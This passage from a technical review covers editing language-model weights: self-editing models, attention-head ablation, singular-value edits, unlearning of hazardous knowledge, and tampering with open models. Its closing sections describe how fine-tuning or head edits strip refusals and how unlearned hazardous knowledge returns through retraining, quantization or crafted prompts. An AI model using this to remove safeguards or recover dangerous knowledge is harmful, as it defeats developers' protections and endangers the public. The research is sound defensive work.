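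The other edit in the combination reverses one direction in the outputs of four heads, two in layer 11 and two in layer 15. Together the two edits raised held-out accuracy by 4.2 points. The six benchmarks tested only the combination, so they don't show how the single-head edit alone affects other abilities.

### Models that edit their own weights

In these experiments, a frontier model edited much less capable models. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can edit itself. They gave each of four Qwen 3.5 models (2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters) access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. Each model could write Python code and request 20 runs of itself, but couldn't use gradients or an optimiser.

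Only the largest model succeeded. The 2B model made no edit, and just 10% of its attempts to run code worked. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 4B model solved no problems with its edits and then withdrew them, while the 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The 27B model withdrew its edit in its first session. In its second, it compared its internal vectors on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. It then removed 5% of the difference from the attention and feed-forward output matrices of layer 8. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

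The researchers then added a safeguard that tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best raised accuracy by 6.6 points, and another raised it by 4.0.

The best edit changed only attention parameters, adding 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. In the standard design of these layers, a higher bias makes the running summary fade faster. The six-number edit in *Keel* had the same effect, so two different editors found that this helps a model finish its answers.

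Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. So although Fan and colleagues describe a model that keeps getting better over the eight sessions, the result is closer to eight separate attempts than to improvements that build on one another.

In another test, each model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward output matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model, acting as the editor, could read only the copy's weights and was told only that some values were corrupt.

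The 27B model computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix. This ratio was 1,397 in layer 30, the damaged layer, and no higher than 162 in any other matrix. The model capped extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others, some of them attention output matrices. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Capping only the matrix in layer 30 would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 lowered it by 22 points. The 2B model again made no edit, and the 4B and 9B models submitted repairs that left accuracy at zero.

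Model size clearly mattered in these sessions, but the comparison covers only one model family and very few attempts by each smaller model. Larger models are also better at writing code and interpreting test results, and the experiments can't separate those general skills from a specific ability to understand weights.

### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

All the successful edits to trained language models removed an obstacle. For example, the 2B model in *Keel* already got 87.8% of its finished practice answers right, so any edit that made it finish more often could raise its score without teaching it anything.

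The benchmark results show that both models improved only because they finished more answers. Across 7,011 image questions, the attention edit to the 2B model turned 519 answers that had run out of tokens into correct ones, while 140 previously correct answers now ran out. Among answers that finished both before and after the edit, 287 changed from wrong to right and 289 from right to wrong. For the 0.8B model, the corresponding numbers were 345 and 444.

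The 27B model had the same problem before it edited itself. In its initial diagnosis, it hit the 4,096-token limit on 80.5% of the practice problems but got 96% of its finished answers right. The damaged copy is an even clearer case because the researchers had created the obstacle themselves.

Takehi and colleagues also tried Astra on a model without this obstacle. Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, rarely loops but is poor at mathematics. Astra's edits raised the model's score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

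Astra did write new abilities into much smaller networks, producing weights from scratch for three simple video games. Maier reports that its Breakout network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for one trained by reinforcement learning, but that the trained network did better in the other two games. Astra first designed a procedure, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. This requires a task simple enough to write down as explicit rules and an empty network to put them in. Adding Spanish or virology to a trained language model this way would mean writing a huge number of associations that also fit the model's existing computation, and none of these experiments included an attempt to do so.

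## How selective are these edits really?

The clearest example of a selective edit is the five-head ablation in Llama 3.1 8B, which roughly halved the GSM8K score and lowered the score on the general tests by one point. But this pattern can arise for other reasons. An edit might change how the model writes its answers, damage something the tests don't cover, or stand out from many candidates only by chance.

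### A head can be necessary without carrying the skill

Ablation shows that a model's performance on a task depends on a head, but not what the head contributes. For example, ablating a head that only helps the model keep track of the prompt can still ruin its arithmetic.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) separates four properties of attention heads that researchers often treat as one. A head is necessary if ablating it damages the task. It is decodable if a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets. The damage is reversible if restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage. The head's output is transferable if copying it into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation there.

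Quirke tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as being odd or prime), dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. For each combination of model and topic, Quirke chose five heads and measured how much ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Selectivity was the drop on that topic minus the largest drop on any other topic, which is a stricter measure than subtracting the average drop.

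Thirteen of the 18 combinations were clearly selective, two had wider side effects and three failed. For arithmetic in Mistral, the loss was 0.951 nats on the target and 0.953 on another topic. Most of the damage came from a single head in layer 0, which resembles the universal heads in the Llama models.

The five heads for clock times in Qwen looked like good candidates for transfer. Ablating all of them worsened predictions by 1.875 nats on clock times and by at most 0.486 on any other topic. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the copied output came from another subtraction prompt, so the head wasn't passing on an instruction to add and apparently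 carried general information about the prompt instead.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and no head passed. A head could still carry a reusable computation, because the test requires overriding a prompt that explicitly asks for the opposite. In a check on the method, even a known task vector never did that, although it raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that left the task open.

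A developer who only wants to disable arithmetic needs heads that arithmetic depends on and other tasks don't, even if the heads' output doesn't transfer. A test can easily miss that other tasks depend on a head, as Qwen's arithmetic heads show. Ablating them lowered log-probability by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 elsewhere. But when Quirke counted exact answers, ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on 120 arithmetic prompts and by up to 10.0 points on other prompts, mostly about clock times. Llama's heads for properties of numbers passed both tests, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the target task and by at most 2.5 elsewhere.

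### An untargeted edit with uneven effects

Edits outside attention can also produce changes that look selective, even when the edits aren't aimed at a task. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) changed two of the feed-forward matrices in every layer of five Llama and Qwen models, applying the same rule throughout and using no task data to decide what to change.

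The rule changes each matrix's singular values, or stretching factors. If *G* is their geometric mean, each value σ becomes

`σ′ = G · (σ / G)^(1 + α)`

A negative α moves the values closer together, and a positive α moves them further apart. Neither changes the directions in which the matrix stretches vectors. If a matrix had singular values of 4 and 1, *G* would be 2, and α = −0.15 would change the values to about 3.6 and 1.1.

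At this setting, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.4% to 55.1% when the prompt told it to answer without showing any reasoning. The effects on other tests varied widely:

| Test | Intact | α = −0.15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.4% | 55.1% | +22.7 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 80.7% | 75.2% | −5.5 |
| MATH, no reasoning | 21.2% | 22.2% | +1.0 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 50.4% | 35.4% | −15.0 |
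| ARC Challenge, no reasoning | 81.5% | 78.9% | −2.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 45.1% | 44.2% | −0.9 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 41.9% | 39.6% | −2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.7% | 32.1% | −12.6 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 59.3% | 38.3% | −21.0 |

Luan and colleagues checked whether the GSM8K gain came from answers that were easier for their scoring program to read. They found no format errors before or after the edit, while the share of wrong answers fell from 67.6% to 44.9%. This rules out a simple scoring failure, but not every effect of format. The program looked for a boxed answer and otherwise used rules such as taking the last number, so it could read almost any answer.

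The edited model may also have ignored the instruction and written out some working. The intact model scores 80.7% when it can reason, so even a few steps might raise the edited model's score without any improvement in arithmetic. The breakdown doesn't give answer lengths for these runs. The edit lowered the score when reasoning was allowed, as we'd expect if it changed the model's style of answering rather than its skill.

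Answer format probably explains another large gain. On four-option puzzles about timetables, setting α = −0.2 raised Qwen 3 30B-A3B's accuracy from 2.4% to 52.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the intact model was almost certainly failing to answer in the expected format.

A uniform change to every layer can raise one score by 23 points and lower another by 21, so uneven scores alone don't show that an editor has found the parts of the model responsible for one ability. Scores can also change by different amounts because the tests require different answer formats or because the model is closer to failing some of them.

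### What an average can hide

If an evaluator had tested the singular-value edit only on ARC Challenge, BBH and AGIEval, the average loss would have been 1.9 points, and the edit would have looked like a highly selective improvement. Adding just the tool-use test would have raised the average loss to 6.7 points.

The general average that Bair and colleagues use has the same weakness, because a 20-point loss on one of its four tests lowers the average by only five points if the other scores stay the same. All four tests are multiple choice, so a model could do well on them and still be worse at writing a long explanation, following instructions, using tools or working in another language. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate the damage, because a few heads in small models mainly affect performance on that format.

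Reporting the largest loss, as Quirke does, makes hidden damage easier to spot. But with many small tests, one will usually show a loss by chance, so the largest loss tends to exaggerate the damage. It is most informative when reported with each test's score and standard error.

### The luckiest of many edits

Searches also introduce selection bias, because the edit with the best score usually owes part of that score to luck. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. The standard error is

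`√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032`

or 3.2 points, so another 200 questions could easily give a score of 67% or 73%. Giving both versions of a model the same questions removes some of this noise, because only questions on which their marks differ affect the comparison.

Suppose a useless edit changes the marks on 20 of the 200 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The net change has a standard deviation of √20, which is about 4.5 questions or 2.2 percentage points. One such edit would rarely appear to gain more than 4.5 points. But if the edits' effects were independent, the best of 100 would appear to gain about 5.6 points on average, and the best of 1,000 about 7.2. On new questions, the expected gain from either edit would be zero.

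Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring their gains on separate test questions, though sampling error still affects each gain. This matters most for MBPP, where the discovery set has only 374 problems. If ablations with no real benefit changed whether one answer in ten was marked correct, the best of 576 single-head ablations would appear to gain about five points on that set, but only about two points on the 2,000-question sets for the other tasks.

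Luan and colleagues chose the best of nine settings using the same questions on which they report its score. A gain of 22.7 points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions is far too large to be luck, but some of the smaller gains might be. The large gain is also sensitive to α. Moving α from −0.15 to −0.20 lowered the score from 55.1% to 24.8%, below the intact model's score.

### Later layers can make up for a missing head

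Ablation can also understate a head's effect, because other components can compensate when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the right answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 1.2, other components must have made up the remaining 0.8.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured this compensation in Pythia 1B over a million tokens of text. For each head, the researchers took the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest and replaced its output there with what it produced on other text. They found partial compensation even in the last layer, where only the final normalisation follows.

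*The Hydra Effect* suggests one way this could happen. In the models it studied, late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely next token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its score less, offsetting part of the loss. Compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages other parts to act as backups.

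Because attention heads can compensate for one another, it is risky to predict the effect of combined edits by adding up their separate effects. A developer might test a mathematics edit and a programming edit separately and find that each has little effect on other abilities. Applied together, the two edits could disable both a head and its backup, damaging an ability that neither edit damaged alone.

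The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of ablating several heads add up. In one run by Bair and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked mathematics head accounted for most of the loss on GSM8K. Ablating the next four as well, one after another, lowered the score by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. Ablating the fifth head lowered it more than ablating the second, third or fourth, either because the fifth head's effect depended on which heads were already off or because the search ranked the heads badly.

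In Quirke's measurements, the effects of ablating individual heads come closer to adding up. For arithmetic in Qwen, ablating each of the five heads alone gives losses that sum to 0.385 nats, compared with 0.364 from ablating them together. For properties of numbers in Llama, the separate losses sum to 0.631 nats, compared with 0.545 together. These are small changes in the log-probability of short answers, where interactions between heads may matter less than in a long solution that can fail at any step.

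### A head's role may not carry over

Two 2025 replications show how much a head's apparent role can depend on the model and the prompts. Both revisited experiments by Ortu and colleagues on prompts that contradict a known fact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues found a few heads that seemed to favour the factual answer. They multiplied the attention these heads gave to the false word, usually by five, and the share of factual answers rose from about 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small. This tests whether particular heads have a particular role, but it changes the attention pattern while the model runs rather than editing the weights.

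*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the one Llama head that strongly favoured the false word had little effect, as did separately strengthening the two that most favoured the fact. The factual share rose only from 15% to 22%. This function may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the method may have missed the important ones.

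The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With the edit, GPT-2 small gave the fact for 31% of prompts beginning with "Review" and 50% of those beginning with "Validate". When asked a direct question, such as which company developed the iPhone, the model answered factually 49.8% of the time without the edit. The edit raised this to 94%, but that figure excludes about 1,400 prompts for which the model now gave neither word. Across all prompts, 64% of answers were factual.

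The results also depended on the topic. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many products in these categories have names that contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator". After the edit, the model gave mostly factual answers for vehicles, computers and internet services, but it still mostly copied the false word for every other topic.

To test what the heads were doing in GPT-2, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by ten. The model then gave the fact for 71% of prompts whose subject contained the answer, but for only 23% of the others.

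They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one. With the heads strengthened at the same setting as before, both GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. Strengthening the heads should have done no harm if they suppressed only falsehoods, so they seem to suppress copying in general.

These heads do have an effect, since changing random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 left it mostly repeating the false word. The mistake was to infer their function from one kind of prompt. A developer who strengthened these heads to make a model more truthful could make it worse at repeating correct information from a document.

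Averages can hide a head's influence. One head in Pythia 6.9B pushes the model towards the false word when the answer is a place and towards the fact when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on that average would probably discard it.

### The case that skills are spread out

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, argue that skills aren't located in separate parts of a model. They pruned three variants of Llama 2 to estimate how much each module contributed to different datasets, and linked the datasets to skills such as memory and reasoning. They then grouped modules that served similar skills.

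The groups had different mixes of skills, but the skills did not cluster by standard categories from cognitive science, such as language or social cognition. The researchers then fine-tuned the group that matched a skill, an equal number of random modules, or all the modules. Training the matching group changed its weights the most but was not clearly better for accuracy than training random modules, and training all the modules worked best.

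This is evidence against a strict division of labour, but it doesn't contradict the ablation results, because ablation tests what a model currently depends on and fine-tuning tests where it can learn. Randomly chosen modules may learn to support a skill they previously had little to do with. Training all the modules also adjusts more parameters, which could explain its advantage even if skills were concentrated in a few modules.

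The best evidence for selectivity comes from two controls by Bair and colleagues. Removing the mathematics heads lowered scores on both GSM8K and Arithmetic, whichever benchmark the researchers used to find them, so the search hadn't just found heads tied to one benchmark's wording. Removing five random heads had much less effect on GSM8K and changed the Arithmetic score by less than one point. On the four general tests, removing the mathematics heads did no more harm than removing the random heads, and both lowered scores by about 1.1 points.

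The two views are compatible if an ability uses many components but passes through a few bottlenecks, as Nam and colleagues' much larger set of mathematics heads suggests. In that case, the edit affects the measured tasks selectively, even though the ability isn't confined to the edited heads.

But the controls don't show how broad the impaired ability is. GSM8K and Arithmetic both involve calculation, and none of the general tests focuses on dates, clock times or copying figures from a table, all of which could depend on heads that fetch numbers.

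### Controls for a convincing study

A study of the arithmetic heads could settle much of this by dividing its questions into three sets, one to find heads, one to choose the settings and one for a single final test. The random control should go through the same selection. Researchers could draw 100 random groups of five heads from the same layers as the chosen heads, keep the group that does the most damage on the second set, and compare it with the chosen heads on the third. An average random group is too weak a comparison because the search could pick heads that did well by chance, while an average group has not been selected for its results.

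The tests for collateral damage should cover skills close to arithmetic, such as dates, times and counting, along with long-form writing, tool use and other languages. Each test needs enough questions to detect a small loss. If an edit randomly changes whether the answer is correct on one question in ten, the standard error of the change in score is 2.2 points with 200 questions and one point with 1,000, so a real two-point loss would be hard to detect with only 200.

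For every test, researchers should record the length of the answers and how many ran out of tokens or broke the required format. Scoring both the written answers and the probability of the right answer would reveal cases where the two measures disagree, as they do for Qwen's arithmetic heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages as well as zeros would guard against side effects of zeroing.

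Five heads have only 31 possible combinations, so researchers can test them all to look for compensation. They should also test edits for different abilities together if a developer might apply them together. Rewording the prompts would show whether the effect depends on a particular template. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers would need to run a new search in each model.

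## Does impairing an ability remove it for good?

Impairing an ability usually doesn't remove it for good. A model that scores low right after an edit may have lost the knowledge, may still have it but be unable to use it, or may recover with a little retraining. Bair and colleagues damage performance to locate abilities, not to tell these cases apart. They distinguish this from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge reliably. They didn't retrain their edited models, so the evidence on how long such damage lasts comes mostly from research on unlearning.

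### Three senses of removal

| Sense | What it means | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The model stops showing the ability in normal use | Benchmark scores | A model that can't use the answer format also scores badly |
| Removal of the knowledge | The parameters no longer hold the information | Rephrased and open-ended questions | A model that writes gibberish also fails |
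| Costly recovery | Restoring the ability takes about as much training as learning it from scratch | Brief retraining | Longer or better-chosen retraining might restore more |

Researchers disagree about what an edit must achieve to count as removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses "true forgetting" only for a model whose answers and internal vectors resemble those of a model that never saw the material. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light retraining can. The lower standard may be enough for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one that anyone can download and retrain.

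Rephrasing questions often exposes knowledge that a benchmark misses. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on a separate set worded differently. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) adds yes-no and multiple-choice questions, because a model can write a wrong answer and still recognise the right one.

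Open-ended questions can also overstate removal. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two of the methods were NPO, which makes the unwanted text less probable, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for that text towards a random direction. Both brought the multiple-choice score close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the models had to write their answers, the RMU model gave the right fact 16% of the time and the NPO model 2%, compared with 70% for the intact model.

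NPO seems to have removed more than RMU, but part of the difference comes from general damage to the model. On a question about RNA viruses, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. It also did much worse than the RMU model on tests of instruction following and written mathematics.

A model can also retain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly change how a model turns its internal vectors into words. If a developer ablates heads only in layers 15 and 16, the edit cannot change the vectors that earlier layers produce for a given text, so a classifier that could read a fact from those vectors before the edit still can.

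### Hazardous knowledge and multiple-choice heads

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that matter for WMDP, but in Llama 3.1 8B they found no small set with a large effect. Ablating five heads lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, the chemistry score from 53.2% to 50.0% and the cybersecurity score from 45.9% to 43.3%.

The four searches also mostly chose different heads. The main exception was head 14 in layer 31, the last layer, which appeared in three of the four lists for biology and three of the four for cybersecurity. But it was also in two of the three lists for Arithmetic, so it probably isn't specific to hazardous knowledge.

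In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head in layer 0 reduced every WMDP score to about chance. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, intact | Without head 14 | Llama 3.2 1B, intact | Without head 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
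| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 24.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

Scores on MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics, also fell to chance, so Bair and colleagues conclude that these heads probably serve the format of the questions. If a developer had measured only WMDP and GSM8K, the result would have looked like a nearly perfect removal of hazardous knowledge.

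The ARC Challenge result supports this. The benchmark also consists of multiple-choice science questions, yet its score hardly changed, probably because the usual test software scores it differently. For MMLU and WMDP, the software lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, but for ARC Challenge it compares the probabilities of the full answers. The ablated head may therefore help the model match an answer to its letter. Asking the WMDP questions without lettered options would test this directly.

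Hazardous knowledge in larger models may involve too many components for a five-head edit. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen 3 8B that matter for WMDP by swapping internal activity between hazardous prompts and harmless ones on the same topic. The top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the total effect, and the rest was spread over many others. Editing 1% of the parameters lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of general performance. Editing 0.1% lowered it only to 53.7%. For comparison, the output slices of five heads make up about 0.03% of Llama 3.1 8B.

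### SCALPEL: small changes in many places

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that whole heads are the wrong unit to remove, because one head can serve several abilities and one ability can depend on many components. Their method trains small changes to the attention and feed-forward matrices until the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. For each question, it tries to shrink the gap

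`gap = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)`

For example, to impair translation, the training makes the model equally likely to give "bonjour" or "adios" as the French for "hello". To impair grammar, it compares whole sentences instead of single words.

The changes use LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing one:

`W_new = W + 8 · B · A`

In Llama 3.2 1B, an attention output matrix is 2,048 by 2,048, or about 4.2 million numbers. SCALPEL gives *A* two rows and *B* two columns, so it trains 8,192 numbers for this matrix. The resulting change depends on at most two directions in the input and affects at most two in the output.

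Three penalties protect the model's other abilities:

`total = gap + λ_1 · text penalty + λ_2 · size penalty + λ_3 · sparsity penalty`

The text penalty is the average squared size of what the changes add when the model reads general text, so it favours changes that stay inactive there. The size penalty keeps the trained numbers small, and the sparsity penalty pushes many of them towards zero.

On Llama 3.2 1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five abilities, including translation, common sense and moral reasoning. Perplexity on general text rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2, and the average score on 24 varied tasks fell from 50% to between 47% and 50%. The largest drop, 43 points, was on sentences about two people where the model has to choose the right name. One competing method lowered accuracy on that task by 38 points, but raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the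 average on the 24 tasks to 4%.

The size of each drop is uncertain because the target tests had only 20 to 40 questions. On a 40-question test, a 20-point drop means eight fewer correct answers. The drop in common sense also varied widely. It was 21 points when *A* had two rows, 3 points when it had one, four or eight, and 36 points for the same Llama model in a separate comparison of six models. The evidence that SCALPEL changes little else is stronger than the evidence on how much of the target ability it removes.

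SCALPEL could be more selective than ablation because it can remove a small part of what each component does instead of all of it, and its training penalises side effects. But Fu and colleagues didn't compare the two. They compared SCALPEL with eight methods that select important components and add noise to them, which can be more disruptive than setting a few heads' outputs to zero. Ablation is simpler, since it needs no gradients and changes only a few known blocks of numbers.

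Neither method is designed to erase knowledge. A model could keep all its French vocabulary and still have a gap of zero on the training questions. Because the gap is a signed difference, too much training could make it negative, and a model that consistently rates the wrong answer higher still has the information needed to find the right one. The main experiments measured the edited models without retraining them. Anyone who has the two small matrices can also undo the edit exactly by subtracting `8 · B · A`.

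### How quickly unlearned abilities return

The most informative retraining experiment compares unlearned models with models that hardly saw the material in training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology in several ways. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

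| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The models trained without biology articles show roughly how much training it takes to learn the subject from the beginning. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much retraining, so it must have kept much of what it had learned.

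In selective gradient masking, the researchers reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer before training. Articles labelled as biology update only these reserved parts. For some of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, they ablate the reserved parts by setting them to zero.

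Setting a head to zero can therefore help remove knowledge durably if training has put the knowledge in that head. Bair and colleagues ablate heads in finished models, which can still hold most of the relevant knowledge elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues' method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. They tested small models and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks.

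Unlearned abilities return in larger models too. Das and Roy took models whose WMDP accuracy had fallen to about 40% after unlearning and briefly retrained them on the hazardous subject. Accuracy rose again whichever unlearning method they had used. Their own, more localised method slowed recovery but didn't prevent it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that knowledge returned under every method tested after enough retraining.

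A fair comparison gives every model the same small amount of retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for instance, uses 50 documents and at most 500 steps. With unlimited retraining, the test would mostly measure how well a model can relearn the subject.

Recovery doesn't always require retraining on the forgotten material. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as GSM8K, also weakened unlearning, though less than retraining on the original subject did. On a benchmark about the contents of books, rounding the weights of a model unlearned with NPO to four bits raised its score on the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3. The same rounding had no such effect on WMDP.

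Better targeting might make removal last longer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) inserted invented personal details into known parameters of models with one and seven billion parameters, then tested whether unlearning methods changed those parameters. Existing methods mostly changed other parameters instead, and attacks could recover the details even when the models' answers no longer seemed to reveal them. When the researchers directed a simple unlearning method at the right parameters, it removed the details much more robustly. But targeting requires knowing where a model stores information, which ablation doesn't show.

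### Why a fixed head gain is easy to reverse

Anyone who has the original weights can copy the changed values back. If the gain isn't zero, they don't even need the original. Dividing the edited output slice by the gain restores it, apart from rounding:

`(g · W_O) / g = W_O`

Multiplying the weights by 2 undoes a gain of 0.5, and multiplying them by −1 undoes a gain of −1. A gain of 0 erases the values from the edited file, but it leaves a block of zeros that shows which head the developer changed. For an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B, anyone can copy the missing values from the public download.

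Retraining can rebuild the output slice without a copy of the original. It helps that the head's query, key and value matrices still work after ablation, so the head still gathers information and only fails to pass it on. In the toy model with the prompt "3 + 4 =", ablating head A leaves scores of 0.5 for "7" and 1.5 for "8", so "7" has a probability of 27%. The head's mixture is still (0.75, 0.25).

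Suppose someone trains only the erased slice to make "7" more probable. With a step size of 1, each step adds the following to the row for "7" and subtracts it from the row for "8":

`(1 − P("7")) × (0.75, 0.25)`

Over three steps, the probability rises from 27% to 48%, 64% and then 73%, its original value. The rebuilt slice has the rows (1.21, 0.40) and (−1.21, −0.40), not the original (2, 0) and (−1, 1). This slice works on this prompt but could fail on others, so a real model would need more varied examples.

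In a real model, retraining can also strengthen other heads that do similar work. Nobody has measured how much training it would take to restore the arithmetic heads in Llama 3.1 8B, but it should take much less than teaching the model arithmetic from scratch, because most of the computation is still intact. Some methods train models to resist harmful retraining, but a fixed gain provides no such resistance.

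### Where head edits are still useful

Head edits make more sense on a hosted model, where users can send prompts but can't read or change the weights, because a prompt can't reset a fixed gain. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, argues that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses if the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted knowledge under expected conditions.

A company that hosts a model should still test whether determined users can recover the impaired ability. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that specially designed prompts could recover knowledge from several unlearned models. After a head edit, such prompts might lead the model to solve the problem without the disabled head. Users can also put missing facts in the prompt, which Shilov and colleagues expect to work even against their more durable method. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it should test the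 ability again afterwards. Setting the same heads back to zero may no longer be enough if other heads now perform the same function.

A company that hosts a model benefits from being able to reverse the edit. It could keep one set of weights and apply a gain of 0 for most users and 1 for those with permission. It could also switch off a troublesome ability while preparing a better fix, then restore it without retraining. Both are much simpler than locking an ability inside weights that anyone can download.

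The method's usefulness depends on which attention heads it can find. It could plausibly limit arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B or programming in the Qwen models, but it offers little protection against the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures, even on a hosted service.

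## What do these edits mean for tampering with deployed models?

Anyone who can write to a model's files can use the same edits to weaken its refusals or spoil its arithmetic.

### Who can change the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Developers also can't recall an open model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded over three million times a month.

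Many people get open models from someone other than the developer. The files have often been modified and redistributed several times, and a supplier at any stage can make a hidden change. Someone who downloads a compressed or fine-tuned copy has to trust everyone who handled it.

Employees and intruders with access to a hosted model's files can edit its weights. Users who can only send prompts and receive answers through an API can't edit them. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. This changes the weights indirectly, but the company runs the training and can build safeguards into it.

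Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) that small changes to a few heads weakened refusals in open chat models. Tampering may also require less expertise now that AI systems can search for weight edits themselves.

### How well open models resist tampering

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need head edits to remove its safeguards, because fine-tuning already works. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, and none of the nine edits individual heads. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. A grading model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1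 for full and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to make them resist tampering. The most effective version lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable in smaller tests. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a developer can damage a model's safeguards by accident.

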